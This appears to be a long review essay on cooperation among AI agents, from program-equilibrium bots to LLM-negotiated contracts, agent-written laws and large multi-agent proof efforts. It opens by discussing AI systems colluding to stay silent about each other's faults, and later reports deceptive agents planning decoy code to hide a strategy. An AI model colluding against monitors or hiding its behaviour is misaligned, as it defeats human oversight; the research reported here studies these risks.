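Duclaux and colleagues warn of collusion, in which agents coordinate on an outcome that they prefer but that defeats the purpose of the people who set up the interaction. Suppose two AI systems are assigned to report each other's faults. If each gains by reporting the other, but both prefer mutual silence to both reporting, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the public wants them to defect. Levine warns that agents able to read each other's code might collude in ways that people could neither match nor detect.

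In the experiments that linked information to cooperation, Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations made up of eight kinds of program. Kinds that scored above average became more common. When the programs had full information about one another, all 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation, and DUPOC survived in every one.

Each program then received a signal that gave only a probability for each identity its opponent might have. The program cooperated if there was at least a given probability that its opponent was one it would normally cooperate with. With that threshold at 80%, every population defected when the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent and cooperated when it removed 48%.

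Treating this figure as a safe limit on what AI systems may learn about each other would be risky, because it comes from eight small programs and assumes one answer to the open question about proof length. If the opposite answer is correct, some cooperative equilibria also appear at low levels of information, with gaps in between, so giving agents slightly less information would not always make collusion harder.

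### Which layer understands

It is easy to change one layer of these programs at a time. DUPOC and CUPOD run the same kind of search in the same logic and differ only in a rule their designers chose. Replacing two DUPOCs with two CUPODs lowers each player's score from 2 to 1. The logic also matters, since PrudentBot stops cooperating with copies of itself if PA replaces PA+1. But a cleverer search that still covers every proof up to the limit changes only how long the agents take.

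Unlike CliqueBot and the simulating program, FairBot produces a complete argument that both players will cooperate. But it uses only the fact that the argument exists, and nothing in its code would allow it to predict that reversing the rule would lead to mutual defection. The logic both players share only determines which arguments are valid. By the definition used here, the understanding lies with the people who worked out why the rule succeeds.

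Even the researchers' understanding is incomplete. Critch reports that he guessed wrong when he first considered two FairBots, and researchers who knew Löb's theorem well made the mistake about DIMCID. Intuition is a poor guide to these programs, so a designer who changes one should prove the outcome again.

### Agents that are neural networks

Real agents are increasingly neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers rather than a few readable lines of code. Nobody can currently prove that a large language model will cooperate in a given game. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge the gap between their "toy programs" and such models, and hope that research into how networks work internally will narrow it.

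Critch and colleagues reply that the theorems do not strictly require formal logic. An agent needs a language that can describe computations, a way to derive beliefs from other beliefs, and the ability to reason about those derivations and how much computation they take. They expect highly general reasoners to have these abilities. Even if they are right, this answers only half of the objection, because a FairBot that reasons well must still be able to prove something about its opponent. DUPOC defects against an opponent whose code it can't analyse, even one that would have cooperated. Critch and colleagues count this as a virtue, because it rewards programs for being easy to understand. But two opaque networks that followed this policy would defect against each other.

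Allowing for chance helps a little. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DUPOC that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with at least a certain probability and, if it finds one, cooperates with the same probability. When that probability is 90%, two copies both cooperate at least 80% of the time. But the program still needs a proof about the probability, and that is no easier to get for a network.

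Levine points to logical induction, a method for assigning something like probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It treats each statement as a stock and sets prices so that no efficient trader with limited risk can make unlimited profits. An agent could use such prices to estimate how likely an unfamiliar opponent is to cooperate. But the estimate could be wrong, so the agent would lose the guarantee that it can't be exploited.

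The objection therefore applies to using these proofs directly on today's networks. It is weaker if the decision is left to a short program that others can read, because the proofs then need to cover only that program, provided the network cannot override it.

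## Agents that write their own programs, contracts and rules

People wrote all the programs in the last two sections. A language model can also write such a program, which makes it both a player and a designer. Before giving models that job, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether models could predict what other people's programs would do. The test used 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library. A model read the code of each strategy and said whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates.

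Always giving the more common answer would be right at least half the time. Mistral Small was right 40.2% of the time when it answered immediately and 79.7% when it first reasoned step by step. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, reached 87.6%. Models did worse on programs that make random choices.

Because the library is public, a model might recognise a strategy by its name and recall how it behaves. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner therefore removed the comments and replaced nearly every name in the code with a meaningless string. The accuracy of o4-mini fell only to 84.2%, so it must have relied mostly on the logic of the code. Claude Sonnet 5 had done much worse with the reworded auction rule. But a renamed program keeps its original structure, which a model might also recognise. A harder test would change one condition in a well-known strategy so that the code looks almost the same but the right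 answer is reversed.

### Ten rounds of rewriting

In the main experiment, two copies of the model Kimi K2 each wrote a program, and the programs played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each model then saw the other's code and the results, and wrote a new program. This happened ten times. The programs could also read each other's current code as they played, so a program equilibrium was possible. Some models had instructions to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively and without deception, and some to deceive when it benefited them.

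The agents' instructions affected the code they wrote. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's previous program and sometimes copied parts of it. Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency, but they did not score much better than their opponents. In a second game, where players collect coloured coins on a grid, one deceptive agent's written plan included a decoy function that looked like a simple rule, to hide a search that simulated the opponent's next move. The program it then wrote has no decoy and does not hide the search. The program also maximises the gap between the two players' scores, although the instructions were to maximise the agent's own score.

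In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and increasingly resembled tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. They inspected the opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards. The models that wrote them still responded to the opponent's code, since only 9.9% of the later programs showed no link to the opponent's previous program.

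Tit-for-tat works because the game is repeated, and it would work just as well if the code were secret. But it can't punish a defection in the last round. Two tit-for-tat programs earn 30 points each over ten rounds, while a program that plays the same way but defects in the last round earns 27 + 5 = 32 against tit-for-tat. A program that read its opponent's code could look for that final defection and refuse to cooperate. Without this check, only the model that wrote the program can retaliate, when it next rewrites the program. Nothing then deters a last-round defection in the final rewrite, because no later rewrite can punish it.

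Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, without requiring the exact match that CliqueBot requires. Ten pairs of independently written programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. When both programs had cooperated in the previous round, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. But the researchers had suggested in their prompt counting the words "cooperate" and "defect" in the opponent's code, and using tit-for-tat if the analysis was inconclusive. Two programs that always fell back on tit-for-tat would produce similar figures without measuring similarity. Counting words is also easy to exploit, as in the tournament Oesterheld recalled. Playing these programs against one that always defects but whose code is full of the word "cooperate" would show whether they had a better test than counting words.

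### How a mediator and a contract change the payoffs

Agents can also design the infrastructure between them, such as a mediator, a third party that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it, following a rule that everyone knows in advance. Suppose a mediator in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Each player can now cooperate, defect or delegate.

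| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Delegate** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is one point better if the other player delegates too. Mutual delegation is therefore an equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because a player who switches to delegating alone still gets 1.

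A contract changes the payoffs themselves. Suppose both players sign an agreement that anyone who defects pays the other 2 points.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Defect** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now one point better whatever the other player does. As with the platform's fine, any payment above one point makes cooperating the better choice, but here the payment goes to the other player and both must agree to it beforehand. If either refuses to sign, they play the original game.

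A small design error can make defection the best reply to a player who delegates. If the mediator cooperates even when only one player delegates, the other player can defect and get 3 points, leaving the delegator with 0. One of the sample mediators in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has this flaw.

### Comparing the mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues tested six models, all released by the end of 2025, in four dilemmas, and told every model to maximise its own points. One dilemma was the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here. In the Traveller's Dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers differ, both players receive the lower one, but the player who named it gets 2 points more and the other gets 2 points less, so each can gain by undercutting the other. In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to contribute to a fund that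 grows by half and is then shared equally. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

The models played each game without changes and with four kinds of mechanism, namely repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts. Under repetition, they played the same partner each round, with an 80% chance of another round each time. Under reputation, partners changed every round, but each player could see the new partner's record. A fuller version also showed the records of the partner's earlier partners. For mediators and contracts, each player proposed one, all the players voted on the proposals, and they then decided whether to use the winning one.

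In this Prisoner's Dilemma, each cooperative move adds one point to the joint score, so the table subtracts 1 from the average payoff to get the share of cooperative moves. The middle column shows the results of a simulation where models with above-average payoffs became more common. The last column covers all four dilemmas, on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 100 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

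| Mechanism | Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma | After selection | Average payoff, four dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0% | 7 |
| Repetition | 77% | 98% | 59 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 41% | not tested | 32 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | not tested | 23 |
| Mediator | 83% | 100% | 70 |
| Contract | 84% | 100% | 80 |

Without a mechanism, nearly all the cooperation came from GPT-4o, the oldest model, which cooperated about half the time. Tewolde and colleagues proved that cooperation can be an equilibrium under each of these mechanisms, so theory alone would not have predicted such large differences between them. The same models played throughout, so the comparison is a replacement test on the infrastructure. The results for individual models, on the same scale from 0 to 100, show how much the agents mattered.

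| Model | Repetition | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 65 | 85 | 114 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 63 | 87 | 106 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59 | 76 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62 | 86 | 56 |
| Qwen3-30B | 54 | 58 | 78 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 24 | 45 |

Contracts worked best for four of the models, but Claude did best with a mediator and GPT-4o with plain repetition. GPT-4o often failed to delegate. In some cases it identified one option as best whatever the others did, but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

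Scores above 100 mean that a model collected payments from the others on top of the gains from cooperation. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. Each pairing ran only three times and Claude's average is very uncertain, but an agent can clearly sign a contract that produces cooperation and still end up worse off.

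Voting also reduces the number of agents that need to understand the design. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperation a best move whatever the other player did. Qwen's contracts fell short of this standard, but Qwen still did well under contracts because it could sign better ones. It was often enough for one agent to design a good contract, since the others only had to compare a few numbers.

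When the models explained their choices, they mostly cited their own payoff and the game's equilibrium. The auction experiments showed that such explanations prove little, so changes in behaviour across conditions are better evidence. Under repetition, a player who defects gains 1 point now and can lose 1 point in each later round. If the chance of another round is δ, the expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so cooperation is worthwhile only if δ is at least one half. Tewolde and colleagues tried 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and cooperation stayed between 77% and 86%. Cooperating is the right response at these values, but a model that had only memorised tit-for-tat would do the same. Running the game at 0.3 would distinguish memorisation from understanding, because only a model that understood why repetition helps would stop cooperating.

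The reputation results look more like a failure of understanding. When players saw only their partner's record, cooperation fell from 54% to 41% to 32% as the chance of another round rose, even though a good reputation should be more valuable when the game is likely to continue. The scoring may explain part of the drop, because it gives early rounds more weight when δ is low. The models were also more willing to cooperate with partners who had no record than with partners who had just cooperated.

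### Contracts the agents negotiate

A contract in CoopEval is a short list of payments. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate richer agreements in a board game called CT-Bench. Two copies of a model cross a four-by-four board of red and blue squares with neutral green corners. Each step costs a chip of the square's colour. One player, Red, starts with red chips, the other, Blue, starts with blue chips, and each also has two green chips. A player who reaches the far corner gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip left, and a player who doesn't gets nothing. Players can promise to pay for each other's steps, and can break those promises. Without contracts, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to keep 1% of its promises and Qwen-3-30B failed to keep 94%.

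Before play, the agents could negotiate one of three kinds of contract. A code contract lists the squares each will pay for, and the game enforces it automatically. A natural-language contract is the same sort of deal, but it is recorded only in the agents' conversation, which another model rereads at every step to decide whether the deal applies. A points contract transfers some of the 20 points for finishing from one player to the other. The table shows the percentage of 80 boards on which both players finished.

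| Model | No contract | Code | Natural language | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43 | 76 | 55 | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82 | 86 | 65 | 80 |
| Llama Maverick | 95 | 94 | 62 | 99 |
| Llama Scout | 71 | 69 | 65 | 70 |
| Qwen-3-235B | 44 | 80 | 65 | 49 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 26 | 68 | 29 | 28 |

Code contracts helped the models that had done badly and made little difference to the rest. Natural-language contracts clearly hurt Haiku and Maverick. The judging model made only three errors in 1,155 approved moves, so poor enforcement can't explain this. Nor can worse deals, since both kinds of contract covered about 1.3 squares per player on boards where each player needed two chips from the other. The players therefore still had to arrange more help during the game. They proposed 3.0 further arrangements per game with a code contract, but only 1.4 with a natural-language contract. When they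 declined to trade, they cited the contract as a reason 74% of the time with a code contract and 94% of the time with a natural-language one.

These agents often acted as if having an agreement meant having enough chips. An agent that understood its contract would have counted the squares it covered and noticed that some were missing. A list of squares in code may simply make the shortfall easier to see. Giving agents the natural-language deal together with a table of the squares it covers would test this.

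### When one side can manage alone

On half the boards, Red can finish without help but Blue cannot. Suppose Red takes the shortest possible route, which is six steps. It starts with 16 chips, so it finishes with 10 and scores 20 + 50 = 70. Blue scores 0 unless Red pays for one of Blue's steps. If Red pays, it loses 5 points, and Blue finishes with 11 chips and scores 75. If Blue promises Red 10 points in return, Red ends with 75 and Blue with 65, and both are better off.

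Without a contract, no model achieved such an outcome on these boards. Code contracts raised the share to 6% and points contracts to 10%. Under code contracts, the weaker player's average score rose by 68%, while the stronger player's did not change significantly. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the stronger player struggles to plan the contract and its route together. In a code contract, Blue can compensate Red only by providing the chips for blue squares, and Red must change its route to cross them. This is probably part of the explanation, but points contracts require no new route and did only slightly better. The trading rules also matter, since both players gained on 20% of these boards without a contract when they could swap chips directly.

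GPT-4.1 could bargain well without understanding what its contracts needed to work. The stronger copy negotiated a net 12.9 points for itself when it could see how much the weaker player depended on it, compared with 5.1 when it couldn't, so it had evidently recognised its advantage. Yet in the main experiment, GPT-4.1's points contracts never left both players better off on one of these boards. Blue owes the points only if it finishes, so Red gains nothing from the promise unless Blue gets the help it needs.

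### Laws for a shrinking fishery

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), agents write laws for a whole community. Five agents share a lake for up to 12 rounds. After each round's catch, the remaining fish double in number, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needs 7 units of fish per round, and one that falls short and has no savings leaves the game for good. After fishing, the agents discuss the situation and propose laws written in Python, which can limit catches, impose penalties, move savings or expel a member. Software tests each proposal and shows the voters a preview of its effects. A law that wins a majority runs in every later round.

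The lake can supply 50 units per round when its capacity is 100, and five agents need 35. With lawmaking, 75.0% of communities reached the end without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% without it, although the difference is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In the harshest version, capacity falls to 56 and the lake can supply only 28 units per round, exactly enough for four agents. There, lawmaking raised that share only from 0% to 2.5%.

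Across all versions of the lake, 16.9% of proposed laws would have expelled someone named in the preview, but only 1.6% of those passed. Changing the agents by giving them more time to reason raised survival in the harshest version to 27.5%, and all the surviving communities had expelled members. Changing the infrastructure by starting with 100 units in a common treasury also raised survival to 27.5%, but ten of the eleven surviving communities kept all five members by sharing out the treasury. Letting one agent pass laws alone raised survival to only 15%, so the vote was not the only obstacle.

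Rehm then took one law from a simulation and varied when its expulsion would happen and what the ballot showed.

| Expulsion | Ballot shows | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | who goes | 8% |
| Immediate | only that one agent goes | 15% |
| Later | who will go | 33% |
| Later | no effects yet | 55% |

Most voters noticed the delayed expulsion. They described the removal in their own words in 67% of their explanations, rising to 80% when they saw the full code instead of a summary. Approval fell with the full code, but voters still favoured the delayed version by about eight to one.

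So the agents could read the law, but it is less clear whether they understood its purpose. When fish were plentiful, a delayed expulsion got 22.6 percentage points less support than a similar law that helped the same agent. This gap disappeared in the harshest version, as one would expect if the voters saw that expulsion could now save the others. But a note explaining the shortage had little effect on whether they would expel a peer, whereas a note requiring evidence and a prior warning cut support by 28 points. Under the worst scarcity, a sentence about duty to the community led 91% to accept their own expulsion, and a sentence about self-interest reduced this to 2.5%.

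Delaying expulsion looks dangerous in this lake. All seven communities whose first expulsion came in the opening rounds survived, but only one of the six that waited until the second half did. These numbers are small, and communities able to act early may have been healthier anyway. A voter might also reasonably prefer a delayed expulsion, since the crisis that triggers it may never come.

The agents wrote the laws, but Rehm chose majority voting and decided what the preview would show. Those choices strongly influenced which laws passed.

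### The price of stopping a bank run

Rules also use resources, which matters most when the system is already short of them. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) simulated three financial problems with seven models. In a bank run, 15 depositors decide in each of 12 rounds whether to withdraw. The bank pays from its cash and then by selling assets at a discount, so each withdrawal makes staying riskier for the others. In debt rollover, eight lenders decide in turn whether to demand repayment from a borrower whose assets pay out later. In crowdfunding, a project needs 14 of 15 investors to pledge before a deadline.

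Fu and colleagues added three kinds of commitment. The bank, borrower or founder could offer to pay those who promised to stay, ask for promises without payment, or leave the participants to form their own coalition. The software enforced each promise for as long as it lasted. The table shows the percentage of 35 simulations that succeeded.

| Problem | No commitments | Paid | Unpaid, requested | Coalition |
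|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 23 | 54 | 71 | 74 |
| Debt rollover | 17 | 51 | 63 | 57 |
| Crowdfunding | 77 | 97 | 86 | 86 |

Only paid promises use up the central player's funds. Suppose a bank's assets will be worth 105 and it owes its depositors 102. If it promises ten of them half a unit each to stay, it owes 107 and is insolvent before anyone withdraws. In the simulations, banks made such offers sparingly and secured 8.9 units of committed deposits on average, compared with 11.9 for coalitions. Across the three problems, paid promises raised the participants' payoff but left the central player no better off than with no mechanism.

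This doesn't show that payment itself does harm, because the agreements differed in other ways. Participants could not leave a paid agreement early but could leave the others after giving notice, and coalition members saw more of what the group had committed. Paying coalition members would allow a cleaner comparison. Paid promises also had the highest launch rate in crowdfunding.

When depositors committed more than 45% of the funds within three rounds, 82% of simulations succeeded, compared with 37% when they committed 10% or less. One depositor, played by Claude Sonnet 5, put its chance of withdrawing at 5%, citing the certified total of committed deposits and the absence of withdrawals. This is the right kind of reason, since a depositor is safer when others can't leave. But any official-looking total might also reassure agents. Researchers could hold the bank's accounts fixed and vary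 the displayed total, as Rehm did with his ballots, to test whether agents check that the total is large enough to save the bank.

DeepSeek's results are a reason to run that test. As depositors, copies of the model kept the bank from failing in all five simulations without any mechanism, which might suggest that they understood how runs start. But as lenders in the debt problem, they brought down the borrower in all five simulations. They did so again with paid promises and with unpaid ones. Only a coalition changed the result, succeeding in four simulations out of five.

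## Teams of language-model agents with a shared goal

The depositors and members of fishing communities in the last section had their own interests, so a contract or a law had to make cooperation worthwhile for them. When one company runs all the agents and gives them the same goal, none of them should gain by defecting. The team can still fail if two agents do the same job, overwrite each other's files or wait for a result that nobody is producing. Preventing these failures depends largely on infrastructure. For language models, most of that infrastructure is in the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and links to other agents.

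### What the infrastructure does

*Claude Code Swarms* describes a typical arrangement, used in Anthropic's programming tool. A lead agent starts the others. Agents take jobs from a shared task list, which makes each job available once everything it depends on is finished, and write to each other through a mailbox. They also need a way to combine their work, usually Git, a program that stores every version of a set of files. Each agent changes its own copy and asks to merge the changes into the main one. If two agents have changed the same lines, Git reports a conflict that somebody has to resolve. Something, such as a set of tests, also has to check the result.

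Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, describe a platform that does all these jobs for mathematical proofs in Lean, the proof-checking language that Duclaux and colleagues used. One of its theorems concerns a cube in *n* dimensions, which has 2^*n* corners. Anyone who picks more than half of the corners must have picked one with at least √*n* picked neighbours. On an ordinary square, for example, any three corners include one that is next to both of the others. Hao Huang's proof from 2019 uses a symmetric table of numbers, or matrix, with a row and a column for each corner. The entry for two neighbouring corners is 1 or −1, and every other entry is 0. The proof splits into three statements about the matrix's eigenvalues, a list of numbers that can be calculated from it:

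1. Half of the eigenvalues of Huang's matrix are √*n*, and the rest are −√*n*.
2. If one deletes *k* rows and the matching columns from a symmetric matrix, the largest eigenvalue of what remains is at least the (*k* + 1)th largest of the original.
3. Among the corners that remain, at least one has as many neighbours as the largest eigenvalue, or more.

Deleting the unpicked corners removes fewer than half of the rows. The first two statements then imply that the largest remaining eigenvalue is at least √*n*. The theorem follows from this bound and the third statement.

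An agent can write that last paragraph in Lean before anyone has proved the three statements, while other agents work on each of them. Prove2Me makes this practical by storing statements separately from proofs. A published statement never changes, and the platform checks each proof against only the statements that proof uses, so an agent can rewrite a proof without affecting other agents' work. In an ordinary Lean project, changing one file forces Lean to recheck every file that depends on it, and with many agents the merge queue becomes the bottleneck. Prove2Me also accepts disproofs, so an agent can resolve a false statement by disproving it.

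Lean can confirm that a proof fits its statement, but not that the statement matches what the mathematician meant. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements were judged faithful to their sources. On Prove2Me, people therefore check the final theorem, its definitions and the main milestones. Agents may add other statements freely, because a badly chosen intermediate step can't make a false theorem pass. To help the checkers, an agent that has seen only the Lean code translates each statement back into ordinary mathematics, and a person compares the result with the original.

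The checker can also be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a few lines of nonsense that Lean accepted as a proof of the theorem because of a bug in every stable version up to 4.33.1.

### Two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. It runs to 129 pages and, like any proof written for people, leaves out many steps that Lean requires.

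Anthropic published the first complete Lean proof in September 2026. Its agents' early attempts failed because, after some initial success, they lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They also duplicated work, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory behind the Prove2Me platform. Anthropic then moved the project to Prove2Me, where dozens of agents finished it in 11 days. Tianyi Peng, who designed the platform with colleagues and also works at Anthropic, occasionally told the agents what to prioritise. People wrote none of the mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem.

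Two months later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) described a second run with neither Prove2Me nor a researcher directing the work. A thousand agents shared a Git repository and an ordinary database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work. The table compares the two runs. Language models read and write text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word.

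| | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Tokens written | about 6 billion | about 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | about 1.9 million |
| Division of work | Prove2Me's graph of statements | one lead, 999 helpers and a database |
| Human direction | occasional | none |

The difference in time is a poor measure of efficiency. A thousand agents working for 28.7 hours put in 28,700 agent-hours, whereas fifty agents working for 11 days would put in 13,200. Tokens are a better measure of effort, and the second team needed a third as many because it found a much shorter proof. It wrote more tokens per line of finished proof, about 1,080 compared with about 460 in September.

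Some of the September proof's length came from the platform. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* quotes Claude's assessment that each theorem was proved in isolation. About a fifth of the lines are exact copies of others, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. About 2.5 million lines are automatically generated boilerplate. Without the copies and the boilerplate, roughly 8 million lines would remain, still four times the November total. Near-copies may account for more of the difference. Isolation let the agents work without disturbing each other, but it also made it harder for them to share what they had written, and the resulting proof is slow to compile. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to write a separate Lean proof, checked Anthropic's and reported in the Xena blog's *FLT* (2026) that it took nearly 20 times as long to compile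 as Lean's whole mathematics library.

### What else changed between the runs

The second run used a newer model, an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, while the first used one roughly comparable to Fable 5.1. The second run also started with much more information. Martin and colleagues supplied the theorem, 59 milestones on the way to it, the definitions these required, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas that the September agents had already proved. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that a better model makes the task graph unnecessary, in the way that a better lift program makes zones nearly worthless.

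In September, the agents had to work out the intermediate statements themselves, and some that they proposed were false. By November, much of that planning was done. So although the second team worked without Prove2Me, it relied on results that an earlier team had produced using it.

| Attempt | Model | Task graph | Milestones supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early attempts | earlier | no | no | failed |
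| September | earlier | yes | no | 11 days |
| November | newer | no | yes | 28.7 hours |

Two more runs without the graph would help to separate the explanations. One would use the newer model without milestones, and the other would use the earlier model with them. If only the first run succeeded, the newer model would have replaced the graph, and if only the second succeeded, the advance planning would have replaced it. The number of agents would also have to stay the same.

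Infrastructure also mattered. Martin and colleagues first ran teams of 100 agents on one shared machine, and had to stop or restart more than half of those runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. In the final run, each agent had its own virtual machine. The harness also sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining, each encouraging it to continue.

The agents used Lean throughout to check whether a proof was finished, so none had to trust another's opinion of its own work. Few jobs outside mathematics have such a checker. Both teams also followed a route that mathematicians had written down in the 1990s. Buzzard says that the September proof faithfully follows this literature and adds nothing to it mathematically. The agents relied on the literature for knowledge that people had already worked out, as Hutchins's navigators relied on their chart.

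Even so, there is good evidence that the September agents understood the mathematics. Before anyone tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma based on a general argument. Another agent worked out a particular case and found a counterexample, so the lemma was rejected before anyone spent time on it. That agent understood the mathematics in the sense used here, because it predicted that a proof would fail and could explain why.

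The agents were worse at predicting their own progress. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major component, and they finished it that evening. They also didn't repair their organisation when the early attempts collapsed, and people moved them to a different system. The November team organised itself successfully, but it never faced a breakdown of that kind.

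### Where the arrangement decided the result

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, reports an experiment with 25,000 tasks and eight models. Its main comparison is between four protocols, or rules for who acts when and what each agent sees:

- **Coordinator:** one agent plans the work and assigns a role to each of the others, who then act at the same time.
- **Sequential:** the agents act in a fixed order. Each sees the finished work of those before it, then chooses its own role or stays out.
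- **Broadcast:** all agents announce what they intend to do, then decide after reading the announcements.
- **Shared:** all agents act at once, knowing only which roles they took in earlier tasks.

Another language model scored the results on a scale from 0.25 to 1. The table gives the average scores of three strong models in teams of 16 on complex planning tasks, such as moving a company to a new security system.

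| Model | Sequential | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.875 | 0.767 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.829 | 0.738 |
| GLM-5 | 0.800 | 0.713 |

Switching from the worse protocol to the better one raises the score by 12 to 14%, while switching from the weakest of these models to the strongest raises it by 8 or 9%. GLM-5 with the better protocol scores higher than Claude with the worse one.

Dochkina makes a larger claim, that among strong models the protocol explains 44% of the variation in quality and the model about 14%. But the 44% is how much higher the Sequential protocol scored than the Shared protocol (0.724 against 0.503), not a share of the variation. It also comes from GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that is not one of the three in the table. A fair comparison for strong models is the 12 to 14% for the protocol against the 8 or 9% for the model, which favours the protocol only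 slightly.

Dochkina's explanation is that finished work is more useful than a plan, an intention or a record of past roles. This is plausible because an agent that can see what others have done can fill the gaps. But the last agent in a sequence can also see and correct everyone else's work, so 16 agents in sequence may behave much like one agent that revises its answer 15 times. Comparing the team with a single agent given 16 turns would show how much the team adds.

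*Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) describes how the programming company Cursor rebuilt the system that runs its teams of agents. The old and new systems both tried to recreate SQLite, a widely used database program, using only its documentation. Given the same models and the same time, the new system passed more of a hidden set of tests with every combination of models. With Grok 4.5, it passed 80% of the tests in four hours, while the old system became so tangled that Cursor paused it before the second hour.

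In the new system, planners only divide the work and workers only write code. This keeps a planner's memory from filling up with detail and lets a worker concentrate on one small job. Cursor also replaced Git with its own version-control system, because Git makes agents wait for each other when hundreds of them save changes at once. *Cursor Agent Swarms*, an outside commentary, lists some differences between the two teams when they did the same task with the same model.

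| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Saved changes | 68,000 | 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts | over 70,000 | under 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Lines of code in the finished engine | 64,305 | 9,908 |

The team made about 1,000 changes in total during this run, and the new version-control system can handle about that many per second at its peak, so its speed probably did not matter here. The old agents had created extra work for one another, for instance when two planners unknowingly built the same component in different ways. The new system requires planners to record such decisions where others can see them.

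This is Cursor's account of its own product, and the rebuild changed many things at once, so we can't tell which change mattered most. The account does show that the understanding lay with the company's engineers. The agents in the old team kept producing conflicts. The engineers identified specific ways in which that team failed, designed a remedy for each, and tested the result on a task the old system had failed at.

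### Where the model decided the result

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports the opposite result: the choice of model greatly affected how agents worked together, while instructions about how to organize made little difference. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game playable in a web browser, using a forum and a shared code repository. Some groups were only told to form teams, some received a list of roles such as programmer and play tester, and some had one agent appointed as chief executive.

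In teams of 80, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents made 876 merge requests and Claude Opus 4.6 agents made 980, and most of the requests were never completed. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview agents merged most of their work, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Claude Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and merged most of their changes.

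None of the teams produced a good game. All the games ran too fast for people and had confusing controls. The newer models coordinated better, but the experiment gives no evidence that this made their games better. The agents could check whether their code merged, but they may have had no reliable way to check whether a person would enjoy the game.

A second experiment measured the outcome directly. Four agents discussed and voted on a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that together favoured the right one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. A single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time.

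The models could weigh the facts well enough once they had them, so the difficulty lay in pooling them. A better model greatly reduced this difficulty, but different rules might have done so too. If every agent had to list all its facts before anyone expressed an opinion, the group would have the same information as the single agent. Anthropic doesn't report testing such a rule, so the result doesn't show that a better model was necessary.

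The studies disagree mainly because they changed different things. Dochkina's protocols determined what information each agent had when it acted, and Cursor's rebuild determined whose changes could collide. In the game experiment, the roles and the chief executive existed only in the instructions, and the forum and repository were the same for everyone, so being named chief executive gave an agent no information about what the other 79 were doing.

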